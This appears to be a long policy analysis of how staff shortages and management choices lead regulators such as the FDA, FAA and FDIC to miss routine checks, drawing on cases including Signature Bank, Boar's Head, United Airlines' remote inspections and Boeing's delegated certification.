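One remedy is to set aside *reserved hours*, staff time for routine work that the regulator can use for urgent cases only if it records the decision. If the hypothetical office reserved 7,500 of its 15,000 hours, it would complete 125 routine inspections in a busy year instead of 100.

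With the reserve in place, the office would have time for only 50 of its 60 urgent cases, at 150 hours each, so ten would have to wait. Some of those might involve greater dangers than the routine inspections done in their place, so a manager needs to be able to override the reserve. The record of that decision should name the inspections that the urgent case displaced and give a new date for each. Ideally, someone other than the person running the urgent case signs it. In a quiet year the reserve wastes no time, because inspectors can always spend spare hours on the backlog.

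Under a 2011 order, FAA inspectors had to complete a minimum set of surveillance activities within the year's work program. In a revised order, the FAA (2015) allowed flexibility when there was higher-risk planned work. This exception is sensible, provided that managers record each use of it. The FAA (2017) later told managers to base surveillance on risk instead of resources, and warned that distorted data would make it harder for senior managers to obtain more staff. An office that drops inspections without reporting it distorts the data in this way.

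A second option is to create a separate response team, so that an accident doesn't pull routine inspectors off their schedule. Holmström and Milgrom's work supports this, since they found that employers can do better by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The FDA took a related step after the Abbott recall when it set up a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods, an FDA spokesperson told Fortune (2024). But that group specializes in a type of product, so its members may still have to choose between emergencies and routine visits.

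The main drawback of a response team is lost flexibility. To handle 9,000 hours of urgent work in a busy year, the hypothetical office would need about seven of its 12 inspectors on the team. In a quiet year, a third of the team's time would go unused unless its members helped with routine inspections. If the office sized the team for a normal year, it would complete all 150 routine inspections in a busy year, but 20 urgent cases would wait.

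Small offices can't divide their staff this way. The United office could hardly assign one of its two engine inspectors to emergencies and the other to routine work. A national team that several offices share is more practical, though its members will know each firm less well. The FAA's national evaluation team examined United in 2024, but the local office still had incidents to investigate and missed 13 of its 22 repair-shop inspections that year.

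The cheapest remedy is probably a written threshold for escalation that defines which warnings justify an immediate inspection, who decides, how soon the inspection must start, and which senior official must be told of any delay. A threshold would have addressed the failures at the FDA more directly than reserved hours or a response team. The agency has since adopted procedures for timing critical inspections during public health emergencies, and the HHS Office of Inspector General marked the recommendation to do so as implemented in April 2026.

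Applying a threshold takes some staff time. If the hypothetical office received 200 warnings a year and spent two hours assessing each, it would use 400 hours. If it judged that 20 of the 60 urgent cases could wait, it would save 3,000 hours, for a net gain of 2,600. But some of those judgments would be wrong. If one in 20 of the postponed cases turned out to be serious, the office would respond late to one dangerous firm a year.

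| Remedy, in a year with 9,000 hours of urgent work | Routine inspections completed, out of 150 newly due | Urgent cases delayed, out of 60 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | A growing backlog |
| 7,500 reserved hours | 125 | 10 | Some of the delayed cases may be serious |
| Response team with 6,000 hours | 150 | 20 | Less flexibility, and longer delays in busy years |
| Written threshold | 143 | 20, chosen as less serious | 400 hours of assessment and an occasional wrong decision |

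The threshold does well in this comparison partly because of the assumption that a third of the urgent cases can safely wait. If only five could wait, the office would save 750 hours. After subtracting the time spent on assessments, it would have time for about six more routine inspections. Managers can test the assumption by reviewing a year of past cases and counting how many needed an immediate visit.

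The FDA generally follows up on open complaints at a plant's next scheduled inspection, which is efficient as long as that inspection happens on time. If urgent work delays the inspection by a year, the follow-up is delayed too. An office that uses a threshold to postpone complaints therefore also needs to reserve some hours for routine inspections, or at least adopt a rule that an open complaint moves the firm up the routine list.

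## Which routine checks are missed most often

When urgent cases take time from routine work, some checks are missed far more often than others. Agencies seldom publish lists of the checks they missed, so most of the evidence comes from auditors and from reviews officials wrote after a firm failed. Those reviews are detailed, but they cover the worst cases. A similar lapse at a firm that stayed healthy would probably never become known.

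### Low-ranked firms

Understaffed regulators can be expected to skip firms near the bottom of their rankings, and the clearest figures come from the FDA's food inspections. GAO found that the agency missed the due dates for about 7 percent of high-risk domestic plants in fiscal 2019, 40 percent in fiscal 2020 and 49 percent in fiscal 2021. For all other plants, the share rose from about 38 percent in fiscal 2020 to nearly 74 percent in fiscal 2021. These are shares of the plants due or already overdue for inspection in each year, not of all 75,000 plants.

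FDA officials blamed that jump on a 35-day government shutdown in fiscal 2019 and then the pandemic, which kept investigators out of plants. A shortage of investigators did not cause most of it. The figures still suggest how a risk ranking works when investigators can't make all their visits. High-risk plants fared no better than the others in fiscal 2020 but did better than them the following year, probably because investigators could make some visits again and went to high-risk plants first.

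The backlog has continued since the pandemic. In fiscal 2023, the FDA missed inspections at 51 percent of the domestic plants that were due for one.

Investment advisers, who manage other people's money, can go even longer between examinations because no law sets an interval for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined about 15 percent of its more than 15,000 registered advisers in fiscal 2022, a rate that works out to one examination per adviser every six or seven years on average. If the SEC picked advisers at random at that rate, about 20 percent of them would go ten years without an examination. It picks them largely by risk, so an adviser that looks safe could go much longer.

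The SEC's coverage was lower in the mid-2010s, at about 10 percent. It rose partly because the agency reassigned examiners who had been covering brokerage firms, which also answer to an industry-funded regulator.

### Distant and expensive sites

Regulators can end up inspecting distant sites less often, regardless of risk. FDA inspections of foreign food plants fell 96 percent, from 1,727 in fiscal 2019 to 64 in fiscal 2021. The pandemic caused that drop, but foreign inspections fell again in 2025 after the FDA lost its travel staff. The FAA office that oversees United Airlines also missed many visits to outside repair shops, some of them abroad.

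Cost also discourages foreign inspections. The FDA spends $38,700 on each one, enough to inspect 2.6 lower-risk plants at home. An office that judges itself by the number of inspections it completes will be tempted to skip the foreign plant, even if that plant is more dangerous than the two or three domestic ones combined.

Some foreign plants also never answer the FDA's notice of inspection, so investigators can't schedule a visit. The agency, which issued guidance on this in October 2022, can put an unresponsive firm on a list that allows border officials to refuse its products. Making that threat takes almost no inspection time, so these missed inspections should be easier to prevent than those caused by a lack of investigators.

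### The reviews that Signature Bank did not get

A regulator can visit a firm every year and still skip the parts of the examination that need a specialist. Signature Bank of New York is the best-documented case. It had $110 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and New York State closed it on March 12, 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures bank deposits and expected to lose about $2.4 billion on the failure.

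The FDIC assigned a dedicated team to the bank. Each year the team planned targeted reviews, each on one subject such as lending or computer security. After each review, the team was supposed to discuss the results with the bank's managers and write to its board. An annual report then combined the findings and included the bank's ratings.

The agency's internal review, FDIC (2023), describes a team that had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time. Its authorized positions grew from three in 2017 to nine by 2023, and 17 different people worked on the team in that time. Other New York teams were also short-staffed. From 2020 on, an average of 40 percent of the region's 61 positions for examiners of large banks were vacant or filled by temporary staff.

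The team leader's post was the most important and the hardest to fill. When the leader's five-year term ended in 2021, the FDIC advertised the job twice, found no qualified applicant, and gave the role to a supervisor who kept his existing duties.

The FDIC planned 49 targeted reviews of Signature Bank for the 2017 to 2021 examination cycles. It canceled or postponed 14 and could not document that another had taken place. Those 15 reviews were about 30 percent of the total, and their subjects included credit risk, private equity lending and the bank's heavy concentration in commercial property. Officials said staff shortages were generally the reason.

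Examiners dropped a review of the bank's financial models in both the 2019 and 2020 cycles. They carried one out in 2021, but it took 364 days from the start of the work to the closing meeting with managers.

The FDIC's examination plans for Signature did not keep up with the bank's growth. Its assets grew from $43 billion at the end of 2017 to $118 billion four years later. Planned examination hours rose 27 percent between the 2017 and 2022 cycles, while the asset figures in those plans rose 144 percent. Signature had an overall rating of 2, meaning satisfactory, from 2017 until the day before it failed, so from the outside there seemed to be little urgency.

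Supervision hours can rise more slowly than assets. Eisenbach and his co-authors estimate that a bank that has grown that much needs about 70 percent more hours for the same intensity of supervision. Their figure comes from Federal Reserve supervisors, so it is only a rough guide for the FDIC, but the FDIC planned less than half of that increase.

### Results that arrived too late

Even when examiners finished a review, Signature Bank often waited months for the results. The FDIC expects a team to complete a targeted review and discuss it with managers within 50 to 60 days, then send its letter within another 45 days. It sent 36 such letters to Signature between 2017 and the bank's failure.

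| Stage | Expected time | Signature's 36 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Start of review to discussion with managers | 50 to 60 days | 24 took 100 days or more |
| Discussion to written letter | 45 days | 18 took longer, including 12 that took 100 days or more |
| Start of review to written letter | About 105 days | 17 took 250 days or more |

The annual reports were also late, by more each year. The report for 2018 came out 62 days late, and the next three were 125, 173 and 197 days late, according to the *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023), which an accounting firm prepared for the FDIC's inspector general.

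The most damaging delay involved a review of how the bank's leaders ran it. In March 2022, the FDIC brought in experienced examiners, who found serious weaknesses and discussed them with managers and several board members in May. But regional officials held back the letter on the review because they had not yet issued the annual report for 2021. That report, issued in December 2022, described oversight by the board and senior managers as satisfactory. The letter followed about 40 days later and was much more critical.

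Two board members complained in February 2023 that managers had given them a milder account of the findings. The bank's formal response was due on March 9, but it asked for more time. Three days later, the bank was permanently closed.

The team also stopped writing some of its quarterly monitoring reports. Regional officials waived the requirement for the last four quarters, most recently on March 8, 2023, four days before the failure. They told the reviewers that monitoring had continued without the reports. Even if it had, a written report would have given senior officials another chance to notice that their ratings were out of date.

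### How much staffing explains

Staff shortages explain most of the canceled reviews, even though the FDIC used at least 97 percent of the hours it had planned for Signature in the 2020 to 2022 cycles. Temporary examiners worked many of those hours, and officials estimated that they needed at least six months to get to know a large bank. Permanent staff had to train them, and supervisors had to rewrite reports. The experienced examiners who arrived in 2022 soon found weaknesses that officials thought had probably existed for years.

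Management choices explain much of the rest. Officials held back a finished letter until an older report was ready, though not because of any vacancy. The regional office moved examiners from lower-risk banks to higher-risk ones, but completed that plan only in December 2022, and Signature failed before the extra staff could join the team.

Staffing is even harder to blame for the FDIC's failure to lower Signature's ratings. The agency concluded that it should have lowered the bank's management rating as early as the second half of 2021. Officials planned to do so in the annual report for 2022, after issuing several critical reviews, but the bank failed first. They could have changed the rating between annual reports, although the agency's guidance gave no examples of when to do that.

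The canceled reviews might not have saved Signature Bank. It failed because it could not raise enough cash to pay its depositors, and none of those reviews covered that risk. Examiners had been raising concerns about it since the 2018 cycle and lowered the bank's liquidity rating in 2019. When the bank failed, it still had 49 open recommendations and three more-serious matters awaiting its board. Slow action on the completed reviews probably mattered more than the canceled ones, and the FDIC considered the bank's own poor management the root cause.

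### Silicon Valley Bank and weak escalation

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed two days before Signature, had a similar problem under a different supervisor, the Federal Reserve. Its assets roughly tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. That growth moved it into the program for larger banks in 2021, but supervisors did not issue its first ratings under that program until August 2022.

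The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Federal Reserve had started work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it.

Staffing played some part in the failure. The Federal Reserve noted in its review that its supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. But more examiners would mainly have produced more findings, and the bank was already slow to deal with the ones it had. The bank needed supervisors willing to impose consequences sooner.

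During the financial crisis of 2008 to 2011, FDIC examiners often identified poor risk management at banks but waited to act until capital fell, which was often too late. FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026) describes the same weakness in the supervision of two banks that failed later, First Republic and Republic First.

The FDIC knew that Republic First's bonds had lost value. Accounting rules let the bank leave those losses out of its capital as long as it could hold the bonds until they matured. When it no longer could, its capital immediately fell below zero. The legal triggers for forceful action depend on capital, so examiners who wanted to act earlier had to rely on their own judgment and persuade their superiors. In 2026, the FDIC proposed rules that would also address other kinds of warning signs. These rules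 may help more than extra staff would.

### Cuts to bank examinations since 2025

The FDIC has since reduced its staff by 20 percent, going from more than 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 during 2025. *Proposed 2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Gentry, 2025) provided for 1,506 examiners of banks' financial soundness, 13 percent fewer than the original 2025 budget, and 378 examiners of compliance with consumer law, 21 percent fewer.

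The agency has also reduced the work it expects them to do:

- In testimony to the Senate, FDIC's *Update from the Prudential Regulators*, its chairman explained that banks now generally need $30 billion in assets, instead of $10 billion, to receive continuous examination. Those in between get fewer reviews and fewer dedicated examiners.
- Most banks with less than $3 billion in assets and good ratings will have a consumer compliance examination only about every five years, or every six if they have less than $350 million. Both groups also get a review halfway through.
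- In September 2026, the three federal bank regulators doubled the size limit for well-rated banks to qualify for a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12, from $3 billion to $6 billion. STL.News' *Fed Eases Examination Rules for Community Banks* (2026) reports that Congress had called for the change and that monitoring between visits will continue.
- From January 2027, compliance examiners will request less information and concentrate on violations of the law and harm to consumers, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026).

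Over three years, a bank that moves from a 12-month to an 18-month examination cycle will have two full examinations instead of three. Nobody will record the third as missed, because it is no longer due.

Gentry told the FDIC's board that the remaining examiners would be able to complete every full examination the law requires. An earlier report by the agency's inspector general had warned that it might struggle to do so, according to American Banker. As of March 2026, the inspector general considered the full effect of the cuts still unknown. Even if Gentry is right, the agency can meet its legal deadlines while doing fewer targeted reviews like those that lapsed at Signature, because these reviews are in addition to the full examinations.

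The case for the changes is reasonable. The FDIC's chairman argued that examiners had been spending too much time on banks' paperwork and procedures and too little on serious financial risks. The changes also fit what Eisenbach and his co-authors found, that extra hours do little at banks with the best rating. Critics quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* expect the narrower examinations to reduce oversight, particularly after staff cuts at all three federal bank regulators.

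The reliance on ratings is a weakness. Signature Bank was too large for any of these exemptions, but its case shows that a bank's rating may be satisfactory because of what examiners haven't checked. The new compliance guidance is stricter about repeat violations, however, and the FDIC will generally take enforcement action when examiners have already cited a bank for the same violation.

The FDIC may change its technology examinations next. In November 2026, it asked banks how these examinations could focus on the most significant risks, including those from AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Specialists do this work, and they were slow at Signature, where the last technology review took 301 days to reach its closing meeting.

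If the FDIC finds that it has cut too many staff, it will need years to recover. New examiners train for three years, and 17 percent of the remaining staff could retire in 2026. Of the six recommendations from the Signature review, FDIC OIG still lists one as open, which is for the agency to rethink how it attracts, keeps and assigns staff.

### Follow-up checks

In fiscal 2023, the FDA followed up on 98 percent of the food safety violations that had led to its most severe inspection outcome, against a target of 80 percent. A follow-up does not have to be a new visit, but the agency did keep track of its worst cases despite its backlog.

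The cases were few enough to track individually, and managers had a numerical target to meet. GAO reported no similar figure for plants with lesser violations, and many of those plants may wait until their next routine inspection, however late it is.

For more than four years, the FAA did not resolve an issue with how SkyWest Airlines remotely returned planes to service after maintenance. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General attributed the slow progress partly to turnover among the FAA office's leaders and staff, poor communication, and delays in getting the airline's data.

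Managers made matters worse by telling inspectors to seek compliance by a method that does not appear in FAA guidance. The auditors recommended that the FAA ensure inspectors do not use general letters in place of formal compliance letters, which suggests that the method was to send general letters. They also wanted a clear procedure for settling disagreements among inspectors. More inspectors would not have fixed either problem, though a more stable team might have noticed sooner that the same faults kept recurring.

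Inspectors were at the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, almost every working day. The Department of Agriculture requires far more frequent inspection of meat plants than the FDA does of other food plants. In the year to early August 2024, inspectors wrote 69 records of violations at the plant, describing mold, insects and dripping water. The plant kept operating until late July 2024, when investigators linked its products to an outbreak of *Listeria* that made 61 people ill and killed ten of them.

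Each record required the plant to correct that fault. To shut down production, officials had to decide that the faults together showed the plant was out of control, and they did not do so in time. Boar's Head is therefore poor evidence for hiring more inspectors and better evidence for a rule that forces a decision, such as sending a plant's file to a senior official after a fixed number of violations in three months.

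### Looking for patterns

Officials could have recognized the trouble at Boar's Head by reviewing the plant's records as a set. Offices often neglect this kind of review because it has no deadline and no firm is waiting for it.

Suppose the ten investigators in the hypothetical food office each inspect 15 plants a year, and a contaminated ingredient from one supplier turns up at one plant in 15. Each investigator sees it about once and has little reason to think it unusual. A person who read all 150 reports would see it ten times.

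GAO found in November 2024 that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its examiners' recommendations, which limited its ability to spot risks emerging at many banks at once. The FDIC also did not require the officials who managed large banks' cases to move to another bank after a few years, a safeguard for their independence. It has since taken steps to address GAO's findings where it considered that appropriate, according to its inspector general.

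Examiners can also fail to use available information about the bank they are reviewing. The FDIC gives large banks a second rating, for the risk they pose to its insurance fund. Signature's second rating fell in the third quarter of 2022, partly because the bank's governance had not kept up with its growth, but its main ratings stayed the same. An examiner who had led the Signature team told the reviewers that examiners don't look at the reports behind the second rating during a targeted review. Reading them would have taken very little time, so this looks like a failure of organization rather than staffing.

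### Checking the regulator's own work

Regulators also need to check that their own tests and inspections are reliable. These checks are easy to cut because inspections continue without them and the totals look the same.

In April 2025, Reuters reported that the FDA was suspending a program that checked how accurately laboratories tested milk. In programs like this, a coordinating laboratory sends out samples whose contents it knows and checks the results that other laboratories report. Without these checks, a laboratory whose tests have started to miss bacteria may go on reporting clean milk. The suspension followed large staff cuts at the FDA's parent department, but the role of the cuts is disputed. The department said that it had already planned to close the laboratory that ran the program, that the work would move elsewhere, and that routine milk testing would continue.

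Officials in the FDIC's New York office admitted that they had not always tracked the length of targeted reviews as closely as that of ordinary examinations. A spreadsheet of start dates and letter dates would have shown the delays at Signature years earlier.

The FDIC also examines the technology companies that banks depend on. In August 2025, its inspector general could not tell whether the program for the largest of these companies worked, because the agency had never defined what the program should achieve. Without defined goals, an agency can't judge which examinations it could safely drop. The FDIC agreed to set goals and measures.

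### The omissions compared

The figures below measure different things over different periods, so they can't show which kind of check is missed most often overall. They are more useful for seeing which gaps an office could close by hiring and which it could close by managing its existing staff differently.

| Kind of check | Example | Figure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to low-ranked firms | Lower-risk US food plants, fiscal 2021 | Nearly 74% of those due not reached, against 49% of high-risk plants | The pandemic, with high-risk plants probably coming first |
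| Visits to low-ranked firms | Investment advisers, fiscal 2022 | About 15% examined in the year | Too few examiners and no required interval |
| Visits to distant sites | Foreign food plants, fiscal 2021 | 64 inspected, against 1,727 two years earlier | The pandemic; at other times, cost and travel |
| Specialist reviews of firms that seem healthy | Signature Bank, 2017 to 2021 | About 30% of 49 planned reviews canceled, postponed or undocumented | Vacancies and turnover |
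| Written results | Signature Bank, 2017 to 2023 | 18 of 36 letters late | Inexperienced staff, rewriting and a decision to issue reports in order |
| Follow-up on the most serious faults | FDA food plants, fiscal 2023 | 98% done | A clear target and few cases |
| Follow-up on other faults | SkyWest Airlines | One issue open for more than four years | Turnover and managers who departed from guidance |
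| Escalation of repeated faults | Boar's Head | 69 violations in about a year before the plant stopped production | Weak resolve |
| Escalation of repeated faults | Silicon Valley Bank | 31 open findings, about three times its peers' number | Weak resolve, and supervision that lagged behind growth |
| Study of past findings | FDIC, 2024 | No central record of recommendations | Poor organization |
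| Quality control | FDA check on milk laboratories, 2025 | Program suspended | Staff cuts or a planned closure; the cause is in dispute |

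## Remote checks, delegation and outside auditors as substitutes

An office that can't send inspectors to a firm can sometimes check it remotely, for example by video, or rely on the firm's own staff or an outside auditor. These substitutes save staff hours, but they miss faults that a visit would find. They do the most damage when an office records them as full inspections, because nobody then goes back to look for what they missed.

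### Remote inspections at United Airlines

In a *remote inspection*, inspectors use video, documents or data instead of visiting the site. The FAA office that oversees United Airlines had a third of its inspector positions vacant and came to depend on remote inspections. In 2024, it carried out 109 of its 273 inspections remotely, or 40 percent, according to AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*.

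Inspectors can do a design assessment well from a desk because it is mostly reading an airline's written procedures. But a performance assessment covers what mechanics do, and on a video call an inspector sees only what the person holding the camera chooses to show.

FAA inspectors answer a set list of questions, and one possible answer is "not observable". The inspector general's auditors read 33 reports of remote inspections at United. In nearly half of them, inspectors had given that answer to at least 50 percent of the questions, Paddle Your Own Kanoo reported. If the sample was typical, the same was true of about 50 of the year's 109 remote inspections.

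The FAA intends the code "not observable" for cases where the airline's operations make a check impossible. Broderick's example is an inspector who has to evaluate de-icing in the summer. If staff or travel money is lacking, the correct code is "resources not available", and FAA policy then requires postponing the check. Managers at the United office avoided doing so, according to Yamat's *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (2026).

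When an office codes an inspection as "Resources not available", the inspection stays on the list of work still to do, and headquarters can see that the office is short of people or money. If the office uses "Not observable" instead, it can close the inspection, and the record doesn't show the real reason it wasn't done.

Managers may have had an incentive to avoid the correct code. An FAA (2016) order for an older work program required a regional division's approval to cancel an inspection for lack of resources. Such a rule alerts senior officials to shortages, but it also makes the correct code more trouble to use.

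The FAA defended the remote inspections as a way to keep up "surveillance continuity" when resources were short, though an inspection with half of its answers missing doesn't provide much continuity. The agency's in-depth evaluation of United, which ended in October 2024, found no significant safety issues, and nobody has shown that a remote inspection missed a fault that later caused an accident.

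Inspectors also had limited remote access to United's safety data. According to AirlineGeeks, they told the auditors that they could see parts of United's safety management records in video meetings, where they could take notes but not photos or screenshots. At a United facility, they could view the records under supervision but couldn't take them away. An inspector who sees only excerpts has little chance of finding problems the airline doesn't raise.

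### How missing answers can distort a risk score

The FAA uses risk models to help decide where to inspect next. Behm told Congress that remote inspections could distort the models' results because the models don't allow for the extra uncertainty of inspecting remotely.

A simplified calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a repair shop has a 10 percent chance of having a serious fault, and a full inspection would find 80 percent of such faults. If the inspector visits and finds nothing, the chance that the shop has a fault falls to

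(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%

A remote inspection that would find only 30 percent of such faults is much less reassuring. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 7.2%

An office that records the remote inspection as a full one will put the chance at 2.2 percent when it is 7.2 percent. Because the risk score is proportional to this chance, the shop's score will be less than a third of what it should be, and inspectors may not return for years. Distant shops are the most likely to get a score that is too low, because they are the ones an office is most tempted to inspect remotely.

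The remedy is to credit the inspection only for the questions inspectors answered and to leave the others open. The auditors also recommended that FAA analysts collect the "not observable" answers and look for trends. This would show which parts of an airline's maintenance no inspector has seen recently.

### When postponing is better

Postponing an inspection is often safer than doing it remotely, provided the visit eventually takes place, but it looks worse because it leaves a visible gap in the record.

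Suppose the repair shop already has a serious fault when its inspection comes due. If the office inspects remotely and counts that as the visit required for the next three years, there is a 70 percent chance that the fault will last the whole three years. That is 2.1 years on average. If the office instead postpones the visit by *d* years and then sends someone in person, the fault will last an average of

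d + 0.20 × (3 − d) = 0.6 + 0.8d years

With a six-month delay, this comes to one year, less than half as long as with the remote inspection. The two options are equal when *d* is about 22 months, so postponing is better if the visit happens sooner than that.

If the postponed visit never happens, the fault lasts all three years and the remote inspection would have been better. That risk is the best argument for what the United office did. The office was already missing many of its required repair-shop inspections, so its managers had reason to doubt they would get to a postponed one.

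A third option is to inspect remotely now and still visit in six months. If the two checks are independent, the fault lasts about 0.7 years on average. Doing both takes more staff time than either check alone. If the office has enough staff, this is the best use of a remote inspection, because the original due date still stands.

### The FDA's remote assessments

The FDA also used remote checks when its investigators couldn't travel. In these "remote regulatory assessments", investigators may review records, hold video meetings and watch live or recorded video of a plant operating. They completed 96 at domestic food plants and 219 at foreign ones from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2023, according to GAO. The FDA didn't count the assessments as inspections or toward its legal targets, so they didn't reduce the reported backlog.

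The reason is partly legal. The FDA (2025) explains in its staff manual that an inspection under the main food and drug law involves agency staff physically entering the establishment. The one exception concerns food importers, who must verify that their foreign suppliers meet safety standards. The FDA's remote requests for those verification records do function as inspections. This makes sense because an investigator who visited the importer would mostly examine the same records.

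In a food plant, the floors and machinery matter as much as the records. A remote assessment also isn't a surprise, because the FDA emails the plant's top manager beforehand. The agency can demand records remotely from makers of drugs and medical devices, but not from food plants, which generally take part voluntarily. A plant with something to hide could decline, although the FDA could then move it up the list for a visit.

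Remote assessments have helped identify "significantly deficient" manufacturing practices at sites that staff couldn't visit, an FDA official said in 2022 (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA official discusses benefits, challenges of remote inspections*). The FDA has also used them to confirm that manufacturers with good records had corrected faults, and some have led to inspections (Schneider, 2024, *FDA updates guidance on remote regulatory assessments*). A remote check is therefore a reasonable way to answer a narrow question, such as whether a plant has replaced a broken thermometer. A fault found remotely is good evidence of a problem, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the rest of the plant is sound.

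The FDA told GAO that it would keep using remote assessments in a limited way, such as to follow up on corrections or to assess a foreign site that is too dangerous to visit. The assessments save travel but not much else, because someone trained to conduct inspections still leads each one, a supervisor assigns it and approves the report, and other staff may have to upload documents or decide what the agency can release. Under the manual, staff are also not supposed to run a remote assessment and an inspection of the same establishment at the same time.

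### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

*Delegation* means letting the regulated firm or an outside body do a check on the regulator's behalf. In the FAA's best-known example, a group of Boeing employees decides whether much of the company's work meets federal standards. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA when they make these decisions.

The FAA sets the standards and chooses which tasks to delegate. Boeing's engineers run tests and produce data, and the delegated group uses the data to judge whether the plane meets the standards. The FAA supervises the group, audits its work and can take tasks back.

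A *type certificate* covers the design of a model, such as the 737 MAX 8, while an *airworthiness certificate* confirms that a single finished plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The main argument for delegation is that Boeing knows far more about its planes than the FAA does. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favor of delegation, says the FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. It gives no source for these figures, but even if Boeing had only half as many, the FAA could not repeat all of their work. Delegation dates to 1956, and air travel has become much safer since then.

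The post also argues that Boeing has a strong incentive to get safety right, since its failures have cost it tens of billions of dollars. This is true of the company as a whole over many years, but less so of a manager who has to deliver a plane this month and may have changed jobs before a fault appears.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX 8s crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a single sensor gave false readings.

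The Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX and found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The review also found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's delegated group. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations.

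*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by House Transportation Committee staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew about the result, but the committee staff found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

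View from the Wing argues that FAA engineers would probably have accepted Boeing's assumptions about MCAS anyway. That may be right, but the engineers would have had a better chance of objecting if they had known about the simulator test. Boeing's greater expertise helps the FAA only if its experts pass on bad news. Since 2020, the law has limited the FAA's ability to delegate work on safety-critical design features it has not yet reviewed, according to a Senate Commerce Committee document.

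### The door plug and the final check

In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair without recording it, then closed it without reinstalling four bolts (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, 2025). The board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA for missing repeated problems with how Boeing documented the removal of parts.

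The accident is weak evidence against delegation, because the FAA had issued that plane's airworthiness certificate itself. It had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX in 2019. By the time a plane is ready for its final check, interior panels cover the places where the bolts should be, so it makes little difference who signs the certificate. An inspector on the production line, or one comparing repair records with the parts removed, would have had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts.

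DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concluded that the FAA's oversight processes were not effective. The FAA didn't require its inspectors to review the checks that show whether a new manufacturing process makes parts correctly, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The FAA's compliance system also couldn't show whether a violation might be a repeat of an earlier one.

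### Returning the work to Boeing

The auditors also found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when Boeing could have its delegated tasks back. FAA officials had tried to return some of them in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that they based the 787 decision on only three inspections, and that problems in 737 inspections were increasing at the time. The FAA agreed to set specific, measurable criteria by September 30, 2025.

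The FAA (2025) then allowed Boeing to issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes from September 29, 2025. Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said that their findings about production quality were comparable, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026. FAA inspectors are supposed to spend the time they save on earlier stages of production.

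Alternating weeks was a good way to run the comparison, because planes finished one week should be much like those finished the next. But the FAA did not say how many planes or faults the comparison included, and when faults are rare, chance can easily produce a difference. Suppose each side checked 200 planes, and FAA inspectors found serious faults in four while Boeing's found them in two. Even if both were equally thorough, a gap at least that large would occur about two times in three.

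Comparing the two sides' findings also can't reveal faults that both missed, such as problems with bolts hidden behind a panel. And Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their work with its own, which may have made them more careful. The FAA could keep testing them by rechecking a random sample of the planes they approve, without telling them in advance which ones.

Despite these doubts, returning the final certificates was probably reasonable. The final check would not have caught the best-known production fault, and the hours it took may be more useful on the factory floor, if the FAA does move them there.

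### Outside auditors in Gujarat

A regulator can also rely on auditors who work for neither the agency nor the firm. The best evidence on whether they tell the truth comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). It is separate from their test of extra government inspections in the same state.

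Gujarat required certain plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the plant's business the next year.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants choose, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

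Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill or equipment.

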